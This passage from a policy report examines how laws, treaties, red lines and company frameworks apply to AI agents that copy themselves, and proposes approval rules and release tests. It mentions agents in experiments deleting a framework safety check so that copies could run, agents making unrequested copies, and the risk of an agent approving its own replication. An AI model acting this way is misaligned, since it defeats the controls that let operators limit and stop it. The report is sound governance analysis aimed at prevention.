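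The argument that open weights help defenders is more contested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A defender can also run an open model inside a closed network and adapt it to the machines it protects.

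Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this argument overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Some evidence supports his view. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a model gives attackers and defenders the same tool, but attackers may be able to use it sooner.

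The strongest argument for releasing the coding model is that keeping it private might achieve very little. Anyone who wants a replicating system can already download Qwen3.6-27B. If the coding model is no better than Qwen3.6-27B at copying itself, releasing it adds almost nothing to the danger and gives users real benefits. A regulator who considered only whether the model could replicate would still block the release.

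This argument depends on comparing the new model with what is already public, and that comparison becomes more permissive with every release. Twenty releases could each be only slightly better than the last and still move the public from a model that rarely copies itself to one that nearly always does. The regulator would therefore also need a fixed limit. The argument also fails for the first open model that makes a large advance. If the coding model could replicate as reliably as Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen, the company would be giving the public something new and could not reverse the release.

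## Reading existing rules for the stage at which they apply

Several existing texts name self-replication as a danger, and others regulate advanced AI in general. Whether any of them covers a system that someone assembled after training is often hard to tell from a summary, because it depends on the definitions. Four questions help to find out:

- **What triggers the rule?** It could be training a model, publishing it, running a system, or the mere fact that a system is able to do something.
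- **Who has to comply?** A duty on developers does not bind a web firm that installs their model.
- **When does somebody check?** A test before release can't include a framework that appears six months later.
- **Does "system" include scaffolding?** If the rule covers only the model, then tools, memory and the agent framework may not count.

For the sample clause, the answers are training with a forbidden aim, the person who trains, the time of training, and no. A single answer can put the web firm outside a rule. For instance, a rule about ability would still miss the firm's system if the system were checked only before anyone had installed a framework.

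### Red lines about what a system can do

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. Participants at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing agreed on a list of red lines. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It applies to exact copies and to new systems of similar or greater ability.

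The red line depends on what a system is able to do, regardless of training. That was a choice, since the next red line on the list, about power seeking, concerns the actions a system takes. The statement also refers to an "AI system", which most readers would take to include the framework and tools.

The web firm's employee asked for the copy and supplied the password, so this copy had both approval and assistance. But the red line is about what the system could do without them. If the password stays in the agent's folder, the agent needs no further help to make another copy, and the agents in the Shanghai tests made copies when nobody had mentioned copying. On that reading, the firm's system crosses the line even if every copy it has made was approved.

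The red line would also fail to cover Claude Opus 4.6 installing Qwen in Palisade's experiment, because Qwen is neither an exact copy of Opus 4.6 nor a system of similar ability.

The statement is not binding. It asks governments to require registration of models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, and it puts the burden on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines. The red line concerns the assembled system, but much of the proposed enforcement happens around training. A registry of training runs would include the company's coding model but nothing about the web firm. The developers' burden is also hard to meet, because even 381 consecutive failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of 1%. A company that publishes weights would also have to vouch for software that other people write.

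The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, began at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The call itself doesn't mention replication, but the campaign's list of possible red lines includes a ban on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers cite the scientific consensus in the Beijing statement for this example, but they don't endorse any specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

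The Global Call's example differs from the Beijing wording in two ways. First, it requires only authorisation, not assistance. An agent that can copy itself without help, but only after a person clicks "approve", would satisfy the example and break the Beijing red line. Second, the example specifies what people may not do, which is develop or deploy a system that can replicate without authorisation. The web firm deploys one. It is less clear whether the company "develops" one, since a model can't replicate without a framework, and a court might decide that the system's developer is whoever put the parts together.

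Z.ai, one of the organisations that signed the call, makes GLM-5.2, the model that directed the worm in Zhou and Freeman's tests. Signing doesn't commit Z.ai to this example, but a ban on developing "systems capable of replicating" might or might not cover a company that publishes such a model, depending on the definition.

A third version of the red line concerns behaviour. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a boundary that AI systems must not cross. A system crosses this line only when it actually replicates without authorisation, so the web firm would not be in breach. This version restricts ordinary users the least, but it allows anyone to build and run a system that could start replicating at any time.

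### A treaty built around training compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligent AI until developers know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty for this purpose, which would be led by the United States and China. The draft does not specifically address replication, but it is one of the most detailed attempts to define training and regulate what happens afterwards.

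A "training run" in the draft is any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters through gradient-based or other search and learning methods. That includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer's purpose is irrelevant, and only the number of operations counts:

| Operations | New models | Models trained before the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | No approval needed for further training |
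| 10²² to 10²³ | Inspectors must approve the run | Inspectors must approve further training |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run | Further training prohibited |
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Further training prohibited |

These limits are low enough to affect many models that can replicate. Qwen2.5-14B, the smallest model that copied itself at Fudan, has 14 billion parameters, and its developer says the Qwen2.5 family was trained on 18 trillion tokens of text. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the agreement, nobody could train such a model for any purpose.

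Suppose someone fine-tunes a published model with 27 billion parameters on a billion tokens of successful replications. The sample clause forbids exactly this, but it takes only about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations (6 × 27 billion × 1 billion). That is about 1/600 of the limit for further training and 1/60 of the level at which inspectors would have to approve it.

Installing a framework requires no training operations. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models explicitly excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, and gives prompting as the example. Scher and colleagues also accept that preventing people from using weights isn't feasible once developers have released them, though they consider it feasible to prevent large modifications.

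They draw the line there for practical reasons. They would prefer to limit models by capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can calculate the number of operations in advance. Training is also much easier to verify than inference. It requires much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could allow a data centre to run existing models but fit it with cables too slow for training. To check that an existing model isn't doing something dangerous, inspectors would have to know what it is being used for. The draft also leaves clusters of up to 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities, although one graphics processor was enough for Qwen3.6-27B to copy itself in Palisade's tests.

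The draft's restrictions on research might cover scaffolding. They apply to research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence, and the commentary lists better inference algorithms among the advances to prevent. A technical body could extend the list of restricted research, perhaps to new kinds of agent framework. That would stop people from inventing frameworks, but it wouldn't stop them from installing existing ones.

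The draft aims to prevent superintelligence, and a web firm's agent is nowhere near that, so none of this is a failure by the draft's own standards. But even a very strict limit on training, backed by inspectors in data centres, would not affect the running example if the company had published its weights before the agreement began.

### Models and systems in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, lists "risks from models of making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models in Recital 110. The recital also states that such risks depend on a model's autonomy and its access to tools, which is close to the distinction between a model and an assembled system. But recitals explain the reasons for a law and help courts interpret it, while the duties are in the articles.

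Those duties apply separately to models and to systems. The provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate others. A 27-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, so the company's coding model could easily fall below it.

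In that case the company has very few obligations. If it releases the weights free of charge under a free and open licence, it is exempt even from most of the documentation duties, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, but neither relates to replication.

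### What the Code of Practice requires

The rules work much better for models above the threshold. Providers can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security part, which applies to providers of models and not to AI systems. But signatories recognise that their risk assessments should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available for inference.

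The testing rules follow the same idea. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, such as scaffolding and tools, that matches both what potential misusers could do and how people are likely to use the model. A provider that tested only a bare model, or used a weak framework when better ones were freely available, would struggle to show that it had met this standard.

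The Code also provides for checks at several points. Signatories must do a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and Recital 114 of the Act also requires evaluations before then. After that, they monitor the model and run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, user access, inference compute or "affordances" (roughly, what the model has the means to do). A new framework that gives a model better tools could be such a trigger. This fits Recital 111, under which the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer after its release.

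This is the closest any binding regime comes to testing the assembled system, although a provider may prove compliance without following the Code. It has two weaknesses here. "Reasonably foreseeable" is a flexible standard, so a provider could argue that a framework with special copying tools, like the Toronto group's, was not foreseeable. And a provider that has published the weights must keep assessing the model, even though it can no longer correct the copies people already have.

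### Can scaffolding make someone a provider?

The web firm didn't develop the model, but under EU law a company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version and take on a provider's duties. If installing a framework counted as modification, the Act would apply to the firm.

The European Commission treats a modifier as a provider only when the modified model differs significantly from the original in how general it is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. As an indication of when that happens, it compares training compute. The modification should have used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model:

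*C*(modification) > ⅓ × *C*(original)

For a model of a given size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. If the original model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to train it on more than 12 trillion. The replication fine-tuning in the earlier example used one billion, which is 12,000 times fewer. A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, 200 times more than the fine-tuning took.

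For most models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A framework doesn't update any parameters, so its count is zero, and adding scaffolding can't make it pass the compute test.

One possible way around this is that the Commission counts compute more broadly for models with systemic risk. As a general rule, providers of those models should include everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, such as compute spent on generating synthetic training data. Synthetic data counts because the model trains on it. Someone might argue that an agent's trial and error, recorded in its notes, contributes in a similar way, but the model doesn't train on those notes. The amount of compute would also be tiny. A 27-billion-parameter model uses about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations to write a billion tokens (at roughly two operations per parameter per token),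 and a third of 10²⁵ is more than 60,000 times as much.

Adding a framework to a model could arguably count as modifying it, because the compute test is only indicative and the underlying question is whether capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. The right framework can take a model from making no working copies of itself to making many, which is surely a significant change in capability. However, the guidelines concern people who modify a *model*. They mention that someone may do this "with or without integrating it into an AI system", so modifying and integrating are evidently different things. A company that integrates a model into a system and puts the system into service may instead become the provider of that system, with whatever duties the Act imposes on systems of its kind. The strictest duties depend on the field of use, such as hiring or law enforcement, and an agent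 that looks after a small firm's web servers would not normally be in one of those fields.

So the answer is almost certainly no. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports this more strongly than the guidelines do, because it presents the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, not just as an indication. Neither document is binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

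The Commission sensibly set a high threshold because thousands of small companies adapt general-purpose models, and few could carry out the assessments expected of a large developer. But the result is odd for replication, since a firm would become a provider by training the coding model on 13 trillion tokens of legal documents but not by giving it a complete set of tools for copying itself.

The European Commission may revisit this. It has promised to review the guidelines as technology changes, and it describes its regulatory considerations on AI agents as "only preliminary at this stage".

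### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also uses training to define the models it covers. A "frontier model" under the law is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" by the developer. Scaffolding adds nothing to this total, even though it might sound like a material modification, because the definition counts only computing power used for training. The law's duties fall on whoever trained the model or began to train it, and the heaviest apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

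The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" also covers what a model does after training. One form of that risk is a frontier model that evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. A replicating agent that nobody could shut down might qualify if it did harm on that scale. The web firm's agent does not fit this description, because it did as its user asked and harmed no one.

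New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, so a coding model that fits on one graphics processor certainly will too.

### How two companies moved replication out of their thresholds

The most direct rules on replication came from AI companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, set out capability levels at which the company had to adopt stronger safeguards. Early signs of autonomous replication were one trigger for the ASL-3 level, which required tighter security and stricter conditions for releasing a model. The trigger was a score on tasks that the model attempted as an agent, so it depended on what the assembled system could do, not on why Anthropic had trained the model.

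In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". Reaching it now led to further evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, rather than automatically requiring them. The checkpoint also measured more generally whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours. A new threshold for AI that can speed up AI research became the binding trigger for autonomy. In 2026 Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from its thresholds. Later that year its researchers published Zhou and Freeman's study.

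OpenAI took a similar path. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, placed replication under "model autonomy", one of the risk categories that the company tracked and for which it tied safeguards to levels of capability, so the *o1 system card* reported on replication tasks. The 2025 version moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a research category, which OpenAI uses for abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either immediate or irreversible. Research categories have no capability thresholds, so passing every replication test would not by itself trigger any safeguards.

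There is a reasonable case for both decisions. Copying does no damage by itself, and what the copies do next may depend on abilities the companies still track, such as hacking. It is now harder to argue that replication fails the criterion of measurability, because Palisade measured the progress from one Claude model to the next, stage by stage.

The Global Call campaign cites the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as evidence that companies have begun to put red lines on AI behaviour into practice. That is fair for cyberattacks, the example it gives. But Anthropic and OpenAI have moved in the opposite direction on replication, which they could do because a company can rewrite its own policy at any time. Such a policy also binds only the company that adopted it, so even the 2023 versions would have had no effect on the coding model unless its developer had a similar policy.

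### Which rules would reach the web firm

Of these texts, the ones whose wording best fits an assembled system have no legal force. Whether the binding laws apply depends mostly on how much compute went into the model.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who has to comply | When somebody checks | Does scaffolding count? | Does it reach the running case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Ability to copy itself without approval and assistance | Nobody yet; developers would carry the burden of proof | At registration and in developers' tests | Yes, on a natural reading | Yes, if a government made it law |
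| Global Call, example red line | Developing or deploying a system with that ability | Nobody yet | A treaty would have to settle this | Yes | Probably the web firm; the company is doubtful |
| World Economic Forum, example red line | Unauthorised replication | Nobody yet | When a system replicates | Yes | No, because the employee asked for the copy |
| MIRI draft agreement | Training compute | States, and through them anyone who trains | Before and during training | No | The company, if it trains a large enough model after the agreement begins; never the web firm |
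| EU duties for models with systemic risk, with the Code of Practice | Putting a highly capable model on the market | The model's provider | Before release and throughout the model's life | In the tests, but not in the compute threshold | Only the company, and only above 10²⁵ operations or if the Commission designates the model |
| Commission's test for modifiers | A significant change to a model, usually with a third of its original compute | Whoever modifies the model | After the modification | No | No |
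| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Training compute above 10²⁶ | The developer | Around release and after serious incidents | No | No |
| Anthropic's policy of 2023 | Success on replication tasks | Anthropic | During development and before release | Yes, in the tests | No, because another company made the model |
| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | No threshold for replication | OpenAI | When OpenAI chooses to study it | Yes, in the tests | No |

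## Writing a prohibition that reaches assembled systems

The web firm's agent can keep copying itself between the firm's own servers without breaking any of the binding rules. A legislature that wanted to change this would probably start from the sample clause, which forbids training a model with the objective that it replicate itself or acquire resources. The clause is worth keeping, and some of its faults are easy to fix.

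### What a training ban does well

Only a few companies can train a capable model from scratch, and they have the money and staff to comply with detailed rules. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider these companies a sensible place for regulation to start. Far more people modify other developers' models. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of existing ones. A training ban also binds anyone who fine-tunes a model, but very few of these people would want to train one to spread.

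The training ban applies before any copy exists, and it covers models trained to replicate, which would probably be the most reliable replicators. The Fudan, Palisade and Toronto groups all used general-purpose models, and many of their runs failed at a single step, such as starting the model on the new machine. Training on records of successful runs might prevent such failures, though none of the three groups measured this.

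With a clear ban, engineers also know what to refuse or report. Colleagues know a developer's aim, and it leaves traces in plans and messages, but an inspector can't see it in a file of weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, including for checking claims about how a company develops its models.

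A better version of the clause might read:

> No person may train an AI model with the objective that it copy AI systems to other computers without human authorisation, except in contained research.

The phrase "copy AI systems" covers a model trained to spread a different model, as Claude spread Qwen in Palisade's tests. The new wording leaves out resources because that part of the old wording could have applied to a shopping assistant. The exception protects experiments like Hintze's.

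No training ban, however it is worded, can cover this report's running example, because nobody in it trained anything for replication. Rules for the stages after training could require a test before release, restrict the publication of weights, forbid people from running replicating systems, or put duties on the makers of agent frameworks.

### A test before release

> Before releasing a model, a developer must test whether agents built on it can set up working copies of themselves on other computers. The developer must use the frameworks, tools and memory on the regulator's current list for these tests, and must publish the results.

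This addition binds every developer who releases a model, whether as a hosted service or as a file. It refers to agents so that the test also covers agents that consist mostly of text files. It is the easiest of the four additions to check because an inspector can repeat the test with the same weights and frameworks and compare the results.

Publishing test results matters because model providers, system builders and users know different things. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents widen these information gaps under the EU's AI Act. The web firm doesn't know how the coding model behaved in tests, and the company that trained the model doesn't know which passwords the firm will give its agent. Publication would at least fill the first gap.

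A test with 381 two-hour trials in each of four frameworks takes about 3,050 hours. Each trial needs one machine for the original and another for the copy, so the test uses about 6,100 machine-hours, which cost $6,000 to $12,000 at the rental prices for a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B. A company can afford this, but most hobbyists who publish a fine-tuned model can't. Testing all 900,000 models on Hugging Face at the lower price would cost more than $5 billion.

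The rule therefore needs to be less demanding for small changes. Williams and colleagues suggest that people who modify a model could show that it stays within the original developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Someone who fine-tuned the coding model to write its comments in Welsh could then rely on the company's test. A regulator could also use a general benchmark to exempt the weakest models, since none of the models with low LiveBench scores replicated at Fudan. That exemption would be less safe if the list included a framework with special copying tools.

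A model that passes can still replicate once a better framework appears, and a bad result has no consequences unless another rule attaches some.

### A condition on publishing weights

> No person may publish the weights of a model that, in more than half of its test runs, copied itself to a computer for which nobody had given it a password.

This attaches a consequence to the test. It uses a harder task than Fudan's because models that can copy themselves when given a password are already public. A condition based on Fudan's task would block nearly every new coding model, while people who wanted a replicator could keep using old ones. When Palisade's agents had to break in, the best open model succeeded in a third of the runs it accepted, and Claude Opus 4.6, which was installing Qwen, succeeded in 81%. A 50% limit falls between those rates, so it would stop only a large advance. Newer open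 models may already have passed it, so the regulator would have to test them before choosing a figure.

The condition binds anyone who publishes weights, including modified versions. An inspector can see that a file is online and compare its fingerprint with that of the tested model. But even a small modification changes the fingerprint, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that open models are often modified and redistributed in many stages across several countries. The same paper notes that users can trivially switch off monitoring or filtering software, which is a reason to doubt a milder condition that would let developers publish any model as long as they also supplied such software.

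*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes restrictions on access altogether. It argues that an open model can operate under constraints that outsiders can verify, whereas a closed one can concentrate risk if nobody can see how people use it. It proposes putting more of the burden on commercial distributors, cloud companies and firms that sell fine-tuning. That is a reasonable way to reach people who rent computing power, but someone with a suitable graphics card at home needs none of these services after downloading the model.

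The coding model could fail at every break-in, and so pass the condition, but still replicate on the web firm's servers, because there it needs only to copy itself with a password. A condition strict enough to prevent this would end the open release of most coding models.

### A ban on running replicating systems

> No person may assemble or run an AI system that is able to copy itself to another computer.

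This is the only one of the four additions that binds the web firm directly. It also binds the firm's employee, people who use OpenClaw at home, and criminals. An inspector who visits the firm can see the framework, the stored passwords and the agent's logs, and can test the system as it stands, but someone outside the firm would see very little.

As drafted, the ban covers far too much. A capable model with a command line and a network connection can probably copy itself, so the firm would break the law as soon as it installed the framework, even if the agent only ever repaired the firm's website.

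### Duties on framework makers

> Anyone who distributes an agent framework must make it ask a person, by default, before it starts an agent on another computer or changes the model it runs on, and must make it keep a record of the answer.

This duty binds OpenAI for Codex CLI and the maintainers of OpenClaw, for example. An inspector can download the framework and try it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes some existing groundwork for such a duty. The US standards agency NIST started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, covering security and testing, and Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026.

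*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that a single permission prompt during set-up does little for OpenClaw-style agents, which keep acting on a schedule long afterwards. It suggests permissions that need renewal, limits on the number of tool calls, and thresholds at which the agent has to stop and ask. A framework could apply similar controls to copying, for instance by asking for permission again after every fifth copy.

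But both users and agents can delete the check. In the Toronto experiments, agents removed a safety check from the framework's code because it prevented new copies from running. The framework may also fail to recognise replication, since it receives only one command to copy a folder and another to start a service. A programmer who dislikes the prompt can write a new framework in about 100 lines. The duty would mainly prevent accidents by people who keep the default settings.

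### Backups, scaling and sub-agents

Companies copy running software all the time, and much of it now includes AI agents. The web firm's backup program may copy its whole disk every night, including the weights, the framework and the agent's notes. That copy isn't running, but many firms also keep a standby server that starts automatically when the main one fails. Deployment software can install a new version of an agent on hundreds of servers after a single click by an engineer. Some coding frameworks start sub-agents, which may run on other machines.

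Automatic scaling is the hardest of these to exempt. A company with a customer service agent might use Kubernetes to keep between three and 300 copies running, depending on how many customers are waiting, and nobody approves each copy. A drafter could exempt this by covering only copies that an AI system makes itself, since Kubernetes is ordinary software, but that would also exempt copies that an agent tells Kubernetes to make. In the Shanghai tests, the agent issued one command and Kubernetes did the copying, so the prohibition would not cover the experiment in which agents made more copies than they needed.

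Human authorisation separates harmless from dangerous copying better than a list of technologies does. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, describes forms of control for different degrees of autonomy. A person working alongside an agent can approve each action, while a person supervising it can watch and step in. For an agent that works alone, people can set limits in advance, monitor it and keep a way to stop it. Advance limits suit automatic scaling because engineers normally set a maximum number of copies.

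With authorisation built in, the ban on running replicating systems becomes an approval rule:

> No person may run an AI system that starts copies of itself or of another AI system on other computers, unless someone entitled to use those computers has approved how many copies it may start, where, and until what date.

The rule now concerns what a system does, so the web firm can install its framework and give the agent a command line. But a regulator can't act until the first unapproved copy exists. A criminal can't approve a worm's copies, because the machines belong to other people.

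The approved number of copies has to cover all generations together. If every copy had permission to start three more, the tenth generation alone would contain 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies. The approval also has to come through a channel that the agent can't use. Many agents have access to their owner's email and browser, and an agent that can click "approve" could authorise its own replication.

Some people would break this rule without knowing it, such as an OpenClaw user whose agent copies itself overnight without being asked to. Penalties could apply only to people who knew about the copying or ignored obvious signs of it. Everyone else would have to shut the copies down once they found out.

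The approval rule leaves little need for a research exemption. The original ban would have made the release test illegal. Under the approval rule, an assessor can approve 2,000 copies on a test network without telling the agent, so even experiments on copies that nobody requested would be legal. Palisade's chain of copies across four countries would also be legal, because Palisade had rented all four machines. Only the training ban needs a separate research exemption. That exemption could require that the researchers control every machine, that copies can't reach any others, and that the controls run where the agent can't change them.

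The rule would still produce hard cases. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post about agents that spread by copying their text files, warns that it may become very difficult to tell acceptable agents from unacceptable ones. A responsible but disorganised owner could have no record of approval for a harmless agent, while a fraudster could keep perfect records for copies that send spam.

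### Whether a developer should answer for what strangers add

Suppose a stranger combines the coding model with a framework built for spreading, and the copies disable a hospital's computers. The stranger is liable but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Legal scholars disagree about whether the company should pay too.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a general rule of strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model enables however careful it was. In one example, a university carelessly fine-tunes a model for medical diagnosis, and a patient is misdiagnosed as a result. Ramakrishnan argues that the university alone should pay unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness, and treats wrongful scaffolding the same way. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses and modifications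 that its developer can hardly foresee or insure against them all. Courts have had the same worry about holding component makers liable when another manufacturer builds their sound components into a defective product.

But Ramakrishnan also rejects as indefensible the view that developers should never be liable for what others do with their models. The article favours a negligence standard, under which a developer is liable if it failed to take reasonable care.

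The Future of Life Institute's bill is harder on developers. If a court finds a model defective, its developer is liable as the manufacturer unless somebody else substantially altered the model in a way that caused the harm and that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. The developer must prove that this exception applies, and it does not cover any change the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Everyone who publishes a coding model knows that people will run it in agent frameworks, so the developer could hardly argue in its defence that someone had installed one. Distributors and users can also be liable for the whole harm, so the hospital could sue a firm like the one in the running case if its agent had contributed.

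Under this wording, developers have to foresee more as researchers publish more. In 2024, a framework with special copying tools might have counted as unforeseeable. That argument would be weak for a model released today, because the Toronto group described such a framework in June 2026.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a developer should be liable for any type of change it could foresee, or only if it also neglected a precaution. Negligence seems the better standard for open weights. The company couldn't stop people from installing frameworks, but it could have tested the model in the public frameworks available at the time, published the results and delayed the release if they were bad. A company that did all this should not be liable because somebody wrote a better framework a year later.

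Giving the weights away may change which law applies. In the United States, product liability covers commercial sale and distribution, so it almost certainly doesn't cover weights published without a commercial motive, as Ramakrishnan explains. Negligence law still covers them unless a court makes an exception. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that open release should bring no automatic immunity, and traces the idea of such immunity to a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities. In the EU, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the revised Product Liability Directive applies no-fault liability to commercially supplied software and treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer.

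Liability can't replace the other rules, because it applies only after harm and the web firm's copy harms nobody. Ramakrishnan also expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that discovers its model can replicate has produced evidence for a future lawsuit. A compulsory release test stops companies from avoiding such evidence by not checking.

### What inspectors can verify

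Training records can show how much computing power and what data a developer used, and interviews may show why, but neither can show which framework someone else will install later. Searching for frameworks wouldn't help much either, because they are small pieces of common code with many innocent uses, and the same framework can repair a website or copy an agent.

Watching every running model would give better evidence, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors would first have to know about every copy. It suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre, which inspectors can then monitor closely. That might work for a hosted model, but not once a developer has published the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers large-scale development and deployment, and acknowledges that some checks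 would miss even large deployments, such as those for cyberattacks, if nobody had made them public. The web firm's server is far smaller than anything these proposals are meant to find.

The best remaining evidence comes from testing the weights and from the traces that systems leave while they operate. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists some companies that could see these traces. Hosting companies could look for servers that send frequent requests to model providers. Model providers could look for requests that resemble those of replicating agents, and payment companies could ask for proof of identity when an agent seems to be using an account. None of these signs is conclusive, since an agent could disguise its requests or pay in cryptocurrency.

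Lawful operators are easier to inspect if they have to keep records. The Future of Life Institute's bill requires developers to keep logs and test results for at least six years, and lets a court hold it against a developer if it can't produce them. A similar duty for people who run agents would let an inspector compare the number of approved copies with the number running. If the web firm had approved one copy and three were running, the inspector could tell that two were unapproved without understanding how the agent made them.

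### Four cases

The table applies each rule to four cases. The purpose-trained replicator is a model that somebody fine-tuned on records of successful replications, and the text-file agent is the one whose owner asked it to set itself up on a rented server. The last case is the web firm's agent if it fine-tuned its model during a repair, as Irregular's agent did.

| Rule | Purpose-trained replicator | Running case | Text-file agent | Agent that retrains its own model |
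|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised training ban | Forbids the training | Doesn't apply, because the company's aim was good code | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply, because no person had the forbidden aim |
| Test before release | Shows the ability, but only if the developer releases the model | Shows the ability, but doesn't bind the firm | Shows what agents on the hosted model can do | Covers only the old weights |
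| Condition on publishing weights | Blocks publication if the model can also break into computers | Blocks publication only if the coding model can also break into computers | Doesn't apply, because the weights stay with the provider | Applies only if the firm publishes the new weights |
| Approval rule for running systems | Forbids unapproved copies | Allows the copy the employee asked for and forbids any others | Allows the copy the owner asked for and forbids any others | Allows the retraining and forbids unapproved copies |
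| Duty on framework makers | Easy to avoid with a private framework | Makes the framework ask first and keep a record | Makes the framework ask first and keep a record | Makes the framework ask before it changes the model, unless somebody has removed the check |

Only the approval rule has some effect in every column, and it allows both copies that a person asked for. It's weakest against the purpose-trained replicator, whose owner may intend to break the law anyway. The training ban is strongest in that case.

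### A combination and its cost

The revised training ban, the test before release and the approval rule together cover most of these cases. The test doesn't bind the web firm, but the firm needs the results to know what an agent can do and set sensible limits for it.

The prohibition should also account for retraining by limiting each approval to the weights in use when the person gave it. If the web firm's agent fine-tuned its model, the agent would need a new approval before making more copies. An inspector could detect the change from the weight file's fingerprint.

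The approval rule also depends on somebody running the system. If an owner abandons an agent that pays for its own server, there may be nobody to prosecute. The law could treat a hosting company as running the agent if the company keeps a copy online after the regulator has reported it as unapproved.

The other two additions matter less. The condition on publishing weights is worth having for a model that replicates much more reliably than anything already public, but not for ordinary coding models. The framework prompt would work better as a technical standard than as a legal duty, since many frameworks depend on volunteers. Firms could then choose a framework that meets the standard, because such a framework would produce the records they need.

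For the company in the running case, the combination would require several thousand dollars in computing costs, staff time to read the logs, and a delay of about four months with one test network or a week with 20. A large company that uses automatic scaling would have to write down limits, most of which it already has.

The burden on small users is heavier than it looks. The web firm's employee would have to record an approval for a job that takes one sentence to request, and renew it when it expires or the model changes. A student who lets an agent manage a few rented servers would have to do the same, with no legal department to say whether a sub-agent on another machine counts as a copy. Williams and colleagues warn that rules for people who modify models fall hardest on small organisations and can push them out of the market. Some small users would give up their own agents and rent one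 from a large provider that handles the approvals. Exempting a handful of copies on machines that one person or firm controls would spare most small users, including the web firm. The limit would have to count every generation of copies.
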